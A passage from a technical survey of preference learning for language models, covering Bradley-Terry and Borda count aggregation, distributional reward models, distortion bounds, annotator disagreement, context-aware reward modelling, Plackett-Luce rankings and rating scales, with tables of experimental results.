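| 10 | 73% | 0.005% | 58% |
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 80% |

At β = 1, B wins, as it should, because the majority's weak preference barely affects its choices. As β rises, people choose more consistently, and A overtakes B just above β = 5.

Comparing average utilities also assumes that a utility of 1.0 for one person counts ten times as much as a utility of 0.1 for another. Choices between responses cannot establish this, so a developer who wants to maximize average utility has to assume a common scale.

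### What Bradley-Terry training computes instead

When people disagree, Bradley-Terry training orders responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to the other responses:

$$\text{BC}(A) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{B} P(A \text{ preferred to } B)$$

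Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited data in which every pair is equally common, and for a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score. The reason is that training adjusts a response's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over all opponents, matches its actual one. Predicted win rates rise with the score, so a response that wins more often on average must end up with a higher score. (They add a small penalty on large scores so that a solution always exists, which does not change the order.)

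They contrast this with least-squares regression, which would recover the average utility of each response if annotators could report their utilities, and would put B ahead by 0.12. The Borda count instead replaces each person's utility with a percentile, the share of responses that this person likes less. If someone's utilities follow a normal distribution, moving a response from average to one standard deviation above average raises its percentile from 50 to 84, but moving it from two standard deviations above to three raises it only from 98 to 99.9. A student who urgently needs to know about grants therefore has little more influence than one who is only mildly interested.

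A developer may sometimes want this, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that the Borda count and average utility rank responses the same way if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. The two rankings differ when people disagree much more about some responses than about others, as they do about the grants.

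The Borda count can also favour compromises that nobody likes much. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, describe three equally large groups who judge summaries:

| Summary | First group | Second group | Third group | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

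The medium summary has the lowest average but the highest Borda count. If people always chose their favourite, it would beat each of the others two-thirds of the time. With Bradley-Terry choices at β = 1, it wins only 50.3% of the time, so the learned order is still wrong, but the gap is close to zero.

Like the scores in the three-annotator cycle, the Borda order depends on which comparisons the developer collects. In another example from the same paper, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, using estimates of how much different groups valued each answer. Changing how often each answer appeared could alter the Borda order in 20% of the questions and the top answer in 9%, though survey answers are only a rough substitute for a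 chatbot's responses.

Voting theory also predicts that annotators may gain by misreporting their preferences. An annotator who wants response A to win and sees response B as its main rival can lower B's Borda count by choosing even a poor response over B.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should output a range of possible scores for each response, to reflect how its value varies with the hidden context. They call this distributional preference learning. In the simpler of their two versions, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and the loss for a comparison that A won is

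$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(A) - \mu(B)}{\sqrt{s(A)^2 + s(B)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. More data would not make the spread disappear, since it represents disagreement and not a shortage of examples.

They tested both versions on HH-RLHF without giving the models information about which question annotators had answered. They measured the effect of hidden context with $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. For the version with a mean and standard deviation, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. A developer could use a drop like that to detect a conflict that nobody had recorded.

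The team also tested whether the reward models would favour harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. A cautious developer can judge each response by the bottom 1% of its score distribution instead of its average. This penalizes responses that some annotators would strongly reject.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
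|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, bottom 1% | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, bottom 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from the cautious rule, because the distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when judged by their average scores. These figures measure how the reward models chose between ready-made responses, not how a chatbot trained with those models would behave.

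Pairwise data do not fully determine the distributions either. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. It also leaves $r^2$ and the order under the cautious rule unchanged, so the scale matters mainly when reinforcement learning weighs scores against its penalty. Fang, Han and colleagues fix the scale with two extra yes-or-no labels for each response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose the thresholds for these labels lie at 0 and 1, and 84% of people call a response acceptable and 50% call it good. Its mean must then be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. In their experiments, other reward models or language models supplied the labels.

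### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility can be lost by learning only from comparisons. A training method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the method's average utility, in the worst possible population and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 would mean that nothing is lost. In the grants example, a method that chose A would achieve an average utility of 0.08 when 0.20 was available, a ratio of 2.5.

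They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same β. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

which is close to β/2 unless β is small. To see where the loss comes from, take β = 5. About 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining users value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. With these proportions, every pair of responses splits the population exactly 50–50. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025 and the others about 0.01, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. If there are many responses, any method will almost certainly pick one of the others and lose a factor of 2.5.

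A large ratio can correspond to a small absolute loss. In this population, the loss in average utility is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If people make two or more comparisons each, a sufficiently clever method might use the links between one person's answers. The bound still applies to any method that rarely picks a response that loses to every other, which includes both RLHF and Nash learning, the method that replaces scores with a game between two policies. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning always achieves the bound, so no method can guarantee more under these conditions. RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees. The last column of the table applies when nothing keeps the trained model close to its starting version:

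| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Smallest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25 |

For large β, there are populations in which RLHF's distortion is about β, twice the upper limit that Nash learning guarantees. When training must stay close to the starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing pairs it has no limit. The exponential growth requires a response that dominates the comparisons but that the starting model almost never writes. The scores of the other responses then depend on how each did against that one, not on which of them people prefer. Developers usually collect comparisons of the starting model's own responses, and Gölz and colleagues have not proved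 that the loss can be exponential in that case. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Nash learning keeps its guarantee when training uses the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, provided it is compared only with models that stay at least as close to that model.

All these figures are for the worst possible population. Gölz and colleagues regard 2.34 as quite reasonable for a worst case, which assumes that people choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. Nash learning does not solve the grants problem, though, because with only two responses it picks whichever wins more often. At β = 10, it also leaves out the grants.

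### What it helps to know about annotators

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn from anonymous data how responses rank by average utility, whatever smooth curve links utilities to choices. They then ask how much various kinds of information about annotators would help.

The cheapest is to record which labels came from the same person. DPO in effect treats a divided population as one person with average tastes, and a better approximation includes how much people differ:

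$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) \approx \sigma(\bar{d}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar{d})\, \text{Var}(d)$$

Here $d$ is one person's utility gap between A and B, $\bar{d}$ is the average gap, and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. When $\bar{d}$ is positive, $\sigma''$ is negative, so disagreement pulls the win rate down towards 50%. The variance cannot be estimated from anonymous labels, but it can be estimated from two labels per person, because they show how each person's choices are correlated. In a small simulation with three groups, DPO favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected version moved towards the responses with the highest average utility.

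A more expensive option is to have every group judge every pair and to train only on unanimous verdicts. This works because the odds multiply. Suppose three groups have utility gaps of 2, 2 and −5 between A and B. A wins 59% of individual choices, although B is better on average. The odds of a unanimous verdict for A against one for B are

$$e^{2} \cdot e^{2} \cdot e^{-5} = e^{-1}$$

so 73% of unanimous verdicts favour B, which is correct. However, only 1.9% of the judgements are unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable with more than three groups, because any loss that trains the language model directly and always finds the best policy must ignore the pairs on which groups disagree.

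They tested the idea by training Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF prompts relabelled by three simulated groups, one preferring long text, one short and one medium. Training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average utility from 89.6% to 93.9%, and a DPO-trained model's from 67.4% to 71.7%. The simulation drew new labels for each pair until all three groups agreed, so unlike a real project, it never ran short of data. Shirali and colleagues suggest that it is more practical to train a reward model for each group and average their scores. That requires knowing which group each annotator belongs to, and rankings of three responses can sometimes help to identify the groups.

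If the finished chatbot also knows something about its users, it can give different users different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a single policy that uses the groups a user belongs to, even when those groups overlap. It guarantees each group the distortion that Nash learning guarantees only for the population as a whole, and the distortion approaches 1 if a group's members share a favourite response. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, though even 1.28 is a modest loss.

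### Three meanings of an even split

All these methods assume that people who disagree have settled but different preferences. But if annotators split 50–50 between A and B, each may be inconsistent, or none may have a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues for the last possibility and also describes weak preferences that the task helps to construct.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish between noise, a split between two camps, and a lack of preference. The distinction matters because each case calls for a different response. A developer might average out noise, personalize answers for two camps, and ask for more detail if people have no preference. Asking the same person again and offering a "neither" option would tell the cases apart.

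| Cause of a 50–50 split | Two people disagree | One person gives a different answer the second time | "Neither", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent choices | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two settled camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Real data would mix all three. To measure the settled part, count A as +1 and B as −1 and take each person's average answer over many repetitions. The variance of these averages across people, $\tau$, is 0 if everyone has the same tendencies and 1 if the population consists of two equal camps who never waver. Saravanan and colleagues show that

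$$\frac{\tau}{2} = P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person disagrees with an earlier answer})$$

If two people disagree 40% of the time and one person changes their answer 30% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.2. Published figures can rarely be subtracted this way. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured how often people repeat their choices, and InstructGPT's team measured how often people agree with one another, but the two studies used different people and material.

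The formula assumes that an annotator's second answer is independent of the first. Annotators who remember their earlier choice and repeat it will look more settled than they are. The "neither" option also doesn't distinguish between a tie, a refusal to judge and two responses that are hard to compare.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data generated from their own model. The method identified all three situations when it used both repeated judgements and the "neither" option, but confused two of them when it used only one. With the settings of that test, their formal guarantee of diagnosing one pair correctly with 95% confidence requires about 9,000 repeated judgements and an even larger number of ordinary ones. The simulations needed far fewer, but in practice a developer would still have to pool similar pairs or estimate the shares for the dataset as a whole.

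### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures real disagreements between annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It uses the individual labels behind both datasets, including those for contested pairs that NVIDIA had removed from HelpSteer2 before release. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators on both sides had a strong preference.

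Three of the researchers then read 50 contested pairs from each dataset and assigned causes. A pair could have several, and these were the most common:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
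| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes and not annotators' mistakes. The causes they identify are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from the text without asking the annotators. A difference in length may explain why two people chose differently, or both may have found the pair hard to judge for some other reason. Researchers would need repeated labels to distinguish these cases. The percentages also do not show how often responses differ in length when annotators agree.

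The scores from ordinary reward models did not reflect the disagreement. The score gaps for contested pairs were about as large as for pairs with a clear favourite, even when the models were trained on every individual label. Zhang and colleagues then compared distributional models by how well they identified strongly contested pairs. The detection score in the table is the chance that a model ranks a contested pair as more contested than an uncontested one, so guessing would get 0.50.

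| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy, detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy, detection |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3%, 0.46 | 68.3%, 0.48 |
| Mean and standard deviation, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 53.3%, 0.55 | 57.4%, 0.57 |
| Mean and standard deviation, Zhang and colleagues' loss | 66.4%, 0.62 | 68.4%, 0.58 |
| Distribution of 1-to-5 ratings | not tested | 65.9%, 0.65 |

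The original loss for distributional preference learning was only slightly better than guessing at detecting annotator disagreement, and it made the reward model much less accurate. Zhang and colleagues' loss also uses ties and preference levels, and it allows for people judging similar responses similarly. These changes restored the accuracy. A detection score of 0.65 is modest, so a developer could use these models to find likely disagreements for review but not to sort a dataset automatically.

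Language models used as judges have the same weakness. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of pairs with a clear favourite. Where people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, it preferred the complying response 68% of the time.

### Stating the context

If people disagree because they imagine different users or purposes, a developer can state the context before asking for a preference. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide the reward model's task into two steps, which are to identify the context and then to judge the responses within it. They prove that the error in a score gap is at most the sum of two parts:

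$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c| + |\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}|$$

The first part is the model's error when it has the true context $c$. The second is how much its answer changes if it assumes the context $\hat{c}$ instead. A model that judges well in any stated context therefore only needs to find out the context.

To test the judging step, they had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should get the response about vitamins and history, while a student preparing for a business competition should get the one about sales. The context was either a one-sentence criterion or a description of the user's situation, and no model can do better than chance without it.

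| Judge | No context | Criterion | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model, after training on such examples | 51% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 52% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People (100 examples) | not tested | 97% | 95% |

The trained model's high scores come from test examples made the same way as its training data. On a separate dataset whose contexts were instructions to a chatbot, training raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%. Models also sometimes ignored the context. Pitis and colleagues took comparisons from Chatbot Arena and added an instruction to reward bad responses. The original Mistral model still agreed with the voters 65% of the time, and the trained one 52%. A model that followed the instruction would have agreed much less than half the time.

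One description of a user can serve for many prompts. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses on behalf of each, and had it guess the profile from some of those choices. Their trained reward model predicted 52.8% of the choices with no profile, 63.7% with a profile guessed from two choices, 76.2% with one guessed from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. Real users are more complicated than invented ones, and even good information about them may not be enough to predict their choices. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) gave reward models full descriptions of users' values and preferred styles and tested them on pairs selected so that the description made the right answer clear, and none exceeded 75% accuracy.

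The results on real votes suggest that finding the context is the harder step. For 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, GPT-4 inferred a context from the prompt and the two responses, which improved the accuracy of three reward models by only one to two points. When GPT-4 also received the voter's choice, the trained model's accuracy rose from 77% to 91%. Part of that gain came from the context revealing the choice, but the gain without that information was small, so developers would probably have to get the context from annotators or users.

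## Rankings of three or more responses

Comparing three or more responses at once can reveal differences in taste between annotators that separate pairwise comparisons do not, even if nobody records which annotator made each comparison. Developers can split a ranking into pairs and train on them with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, or model the whole ranking as a single event.

The standard model of a whole order is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to longer lists. As in the theorem on cycles, the annotator picks the best response first, then the best of the rest, and so on, with $e^{r}$ as each response's weight:

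$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(y_i)}}{e^{r(y_i)} + e^{r(y_{i+1})} + \dots + e^{r(y_K)}}$$

Suppose A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0. The three values of $e^r$ are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so A comes first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. B then beats C with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.49, and the reverse order has probability 0.02. If an annotator ranks only the top two of five responses, the formula has only two factors.

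The original DPO paper included a version for rankings, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) recounts. This version makes the same substitution for the scores as ordinary DPO, so $Z(x)$ cancels again. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that with two responses, the loss is the same as DPO's.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

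Each InstructGPT ranking covered four to nine responses and so gave 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs are not independent, because an annotator who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. One mistake can also affect many pairs. An annotator who misreads the best of nine responses and ranks it last gets eight pairs wrong.

At first the team shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, because each response could appear in up to eight separate updates. Putting all the pairs from a ranking in one update and averaging their losses stopped the overfitting. It also saved computation, since the reward model had to process each response only once.

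In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared splitting rankings into pairs with fitting whole rankings. They assumed that people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the true score is a weighted sum of known features, so training only has to find the weights. They proved that both methods converge on the true weights. Splitting works because each pair in a Plackett-Luce ranking follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so the method uses the right probability for each pair even though it wrongly treats the pairs as independent.

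However, fitting the whole ranking uses the data better than splitting it into pairs. Zhu and colleagues proved that its estimates vary less in large samples. In their simulations, it had smaller errors with four and nine responses, and the advantage was greater with nine. Their variance formulas imply that when all responses are equally good and each has its own score to learn, splitting needs about 6% more rankings of four responses, or 14% more rankings of nine, to reach the same accuracy. These differences are small enough that splitting may still be worthwhile if it has other advantages.

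### Information and effort

Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, so a ranking of them carries at most $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits, while six unrelated comparisons could carry 6 bits.

| Question about four responses | Possible answers | Most information | Pairs it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these two is better? | 2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Which is best? | 4 | 2 bits | 3 |
| Which are best and worst? | 12 | 3.6 bits | 5 |
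| What is the full order? | 24 | 4.6 bits | 6 |

Counting pairs exaggerates how much information long rankings provide. Under the Plackett-Luce model, if the responses are equally good, a ranking of four determines their scores about as precisely as 3.8 independent comparisons. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs but is only about as informative as 12 independent comparisons.

Sorting also takes effort. An annotator who compares two responses at a time may need five comparisons to sort four responses and 19 to sort nine. Ranking saves effort mostly by reducing reading, since comparing five pairs with no responses in common would require reading ten responses instead of four. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation from decision-making research to compare no more than seven options. InstructGPT's longest rankings exceeded that limit.

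If annotators name only the best and worst responses, they don't have to rank the middle ones, which are often the hardest to tell apart. This settles five of the six pairs among four responses, and 15 of the 36 among nine. Tang and Feng (2025) point out in *Beyond Pairwise* that academic researchers often keep only one pair, scoring several responses with a reward model and discarding all but the top and bottom ones.

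### What only rankings reveal

In one hypothetical population, half the people rank three responses A-B-C and the other half rank them C-B-A. In another, half rank them B-A-C and half C-A-B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so no number of anonymous pairwise comparisons could distinguish the two. Each response also has the same Borda count in both.

One population ranks the responses A-B-C or C-B-A, while the other ranks them B-A-C or C-A-B. Asking people for the best of three is enough to distinguish the populations, because nobody in the first would choose B. A chatbot that shows its users two answers would have to show A and C to the first population, and B and C to the second, to give everyone their favourite.

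*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) generalizes this point. In its model, a person's score for a response is $\theta \cdot \psi(x, y)$, where $\psi$ lists features of the response, such as relevance and style, and $\theta$ holds the person's weights on those features. Each person makes one choice, which follows the Plackett-Luce model with their own scores. The aim is to recover how $\theta$ varies across the population.

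Pairs are not enough. If half the people have weights $\theta$ and half have $-\theta$, every pair splits evenly, whatever $\theta$ is. Take a single feature, with the values 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C:

| Weights in the population | Every pair | Best of three: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 1 for half, −1 for half | 50% | 38%, 24%, 38% |
| 2 for half, −2 for half | 50% | 44%, 12%, 44% |

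People choose B less often when the two camps are further apart. Choices among three responses therefore show both that the camps exist and how strongly they differ.

Chidambaram and colleagues take their positive result from a 2012 theorem in econometrics. With unlimited people, one choice each determines the whole distribution of weights, provided that:

- each choice is among at least three responses;
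- the features of the responses can vary in every direction around zero;
- people's weights are unrelated to the prompts and responses they see;
- very large weights are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution.

The condition on features is hard to meet for text, because a language model represents a response with thousands of features that do not vary freely. The third condition holds if a developer assigns prompts at random, but probably not if people judge answers to their own questions, because someone who asks for poems may have different tastes from someone who asks for code. The theorem also doesn't establish how many choices are enough in practice.

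Pairwise comparisons can identify the weight a person gives each feature if that person judges enough varied pairs, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

### Finding the camps

To use such data, Chidambaram and colleagues developed EM-DPO, which trains several copies of a language model, one for each assumed type of annotator. It first estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, based on how well each copy predicts that annotator's choices. For example, if there are two equally common types, and their copies assign probabilities of 60% and 20% to an annotator's choice, the annotator has a 75% chance of belonging to the first type. EM-DPO then trains every copy on all the choices, weighted by these probabilities, updates the estimated size of each type, and repeats both steps.

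They tested it on simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice between two or among three short phrases that described a personality. The table gives how often the best-matching copy predicted the choices of each personality:

| Training | One personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, one model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
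| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| A model for each known personality | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices among three improved accuracy on the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, and slightly reduced it on the third. Even for the opposites, they closed less than half of the gap to the models trained with known personalities. A choice among three also carries more information than a choice between two, so part of the gain may come from the extra information rather than from identifiability. The simulated users also followed the assumed model exactly.

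In another test, which used pairs drawn from opinion polls in four countries and 32 answers per simulated user, EM-DPO predicted choices about as well as ordinary DPO. Chidambaram and colleagues then combined the copies into a single model that limits how much the worst-served group loses compared with having a model trained for it alone. The largest loss for any group was 1.73, compared with 3.18 under ordinary DPO.

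*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming types or known features. It models people's scores with a multivariate normal distribution, in which liking one item can go with liking or disliking another. Choices of the best of three items can determine these correlations, but pairwise comparisons cannot.

They also used real preferences, for sushi, films and jokes rather than text. Their correlated model predicted which of two items a person would choose, given that person's ranking of four others. On the sushi data in which everyone ranked every item, it was right 68% of the time when trained on choices among three and 65% when trained on pairs. A model with one score per item was right 66% of the time. On films and jokes, the correlated model was hardly better than the single-score model. Correlations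 mattered more for choosing a menu of two. The single-score model selected tuna and fatty tuna, which appeal to the same people. The correlated model replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion, and more people then found their favourite on the menu.

### When two responses are nearly the same

In the population with weights of 2 and −2, A and B are each chosen half the time when compared as a pair. When C is also available, people choose A almost four times as often as B. A Plackett-Luce model with one score per response cannot represent this change, because it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding an option never changes the relative odds of the others. Departures from this assumption, which reveal groups of annotators with different preferences, therefore cause errors in an ordinary reward model.

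The Plackett-Luce model can make serious errors when some responses are near-duplicates. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, give the example of guessing someone's favourite pet, where "dog" and "cat" are equally likely to be right. If "feline" is added as a third option, the model predicts that people will choose each word a third of the time. But half would still choose "dog", and the other half would split between "cat" and "feline".

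The same thing can reverse a reward model's preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer a detailed answer to a short one, and annotators see two nearly identical detailed answers and one short one. The detailed answers get 30% of first choices each and the short one gets 40%, so a model trained on first choices gives the short answer the highest score. Full rankings from the same people, with the two detailed answers in random order, do better:

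| Training data | Score gap, detailed minus short | Predicted preference for detailed (true value 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three | −0.29 | 43% |
| Whole ranking | 0.69 | 67% |
| Ranking split into pairs | 0.41 | 60% |

Fitting the whole ranking now errs in the other direction. If only 45% of people preferred the detailed answers, this method would still score them slightly above the short one. Splitting the ranking into pairs gives the correct result in both cases, because each pair keeps its true win rate. So the advantage that Zhu and colleagues proved for whole rankings depends on the Plackett-Luce model being correct. A developer whose lists contain near-copies may do better with pairs.

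Using pairs only partly solves the problem. When no scores fit the win rates exactly, adding a copy of one response gives its comparisons more weight, which can change the scores of the others. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that pairwise methods be required to keep the whole reward function unchanged when a copy is added, if the win rates are accurate. This is stricter than the usual requirement in voting theory, which applies only to the winner.

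Xu, Dong and colleagues demonstrated the reversal with a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. A simulated annotator, also GPT-4, chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs when each training example contained one answer from each model, but in fewer than half when each contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The researchers report similar results for other prompts but give figures only for this one.

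Asking annotators to pick the best of several responses can lead training to favour what most people like less, and a good starting model can make this more likely. Suppose responses come in two styles, people care only about style, and annotators pick the best of four. If the starting model uses the more popular style 80% of the time, the theory of Xu, Dong and colleagues implies that training will favour the other style unless more than 66% of people prefer the popular one. If the starting model uses the popular style 90% of the time, the threshold rises to 71%. When annotators compare pairs instead, a simple majority is always enough.

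Rankings are also ordinal, so they do not show whether the second and third responses differ by a misplaced comma or a dangerous drug dose. The number of responses ranked between two others does not measure the difference either, because it depends on which responses the developer happened to sample. A developer who wants annotators to report how much better one response is than another would still need strength labels.

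### Training on whole rankings

Recent experiments mostly favour training on whole rankings, though few isolate the reason. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compared DPO with its Plackett-Luce version for the same number of training steps. The Plackett-Luce version reproduced the correct rankings better at every model size. But splitting a ranking of four responses into pairs produces six training examples, so the two methods may not have trained on the same number of rankings. The Plackett-Luce loss also directly trains the model to reproduce rankings, which is what the test measured.

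Tang and Feng come closer to a comparison at equal data. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on lists of five responses and used a reward model to pick the best two in order. They then either modelled that partial ranking whole or split it into the seven pairs it implies. The table gives the trained models' win rates on two benchmarks and against the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, with a language model as judge:

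| Training data and method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, DPO | 40.2% | 32.6% | 62.4% |
| Top two, split into pairs, DPO | 38.5% | 29.6% | 52.0% |
| Best only, Plackett-Luce | 48.1% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
| Top two, Plackett-Luce | 47.7% | 35.8% | 64.0% |
| Pairs, Mallows | 48.7% | 36.5% | 66.3% |
| Top two, Mallows | 53.0% | 37.2% | 68.9% |

With the same top-two rankings, the Plackett-Luce version beat the split version by 6 to 12 points, much more than the small difference in statistical efficiency would suggest. The split version even did worse than ordinary DPO, which used less information, so something else may have gone wrong in training, as it did at first with InstructGPT.

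The choice of loss function mattered at least as much as the amount of feedback. The Mallows method assumes that the chance of a choice depends only on a response's place in the true order, not on score gaps. Trained on pairs alone, it did slightly better than the Plackett-Luce method with top-two rankings. Adding the second-best response did not clearly help the Plackett-Luce method. Longer answers explain part of the gains. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, ordinary DPO scored 41.2%, the Plackett-Luce method 40.1% and the Mallows method 42.0% with top-two rankings.

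Longer rankings did not steadily improve results. With the Mallows method, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 53.0% for the top two of five responses, 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for the full order, with uncertainties of about 1.7 points. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to judge and so add noise. Their rankings came from a reward model, and people might find the lower places even harder to judge because they get tired.

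Annotators can rank some responses as tied. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) describes a method that groups tied responses together and compares each response only with those in strictly worse groups.

A developer could also spend the same budget on better-chosen pairs. Because a label usually costs much more than another response, Han, Goyal and Ma (*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, 2026) generate a large pool of responses for each prompt and ask annotators to compare only the most informative pairs. In their DPO experiments, this gave better results than common ways of choosing pairs, for the same number of labels. They did not compare it with rankings, which would require measuring how long people take to sort a list.

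## Ratings of single responses

Ratings score each response on a fixed scale, so unlike a choice or a tie, they can show that both responses to a prompt are bad. As Viano, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), it makes sense for a model to imitate both responses if both are good and to avoid both if both are bad.

Ratings also allow comparisons across prompts. Bradley-Terry scores only show how responses to the same prompt compare with each other, whereas rating a recipe 2 and a poem 4 puts both on one scale. A rating also needs only one response, so a chatbot can collect ratings from users who see a single answer. All three advantages depend on different raters using the numbers in roughly the same way.

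### Personal scales

Suppose a lenient annotator and a strict one have each rated a few hundred randomly assigned responses. The lenient annotator then rates response A, and the strict one rates response B.

| | Lenient annotator | Strict annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Average of past ratings | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Standard deviation | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| New rating | A: 4 | B: 3 |
| New rating, normalized | −0.5 | +0.5 |

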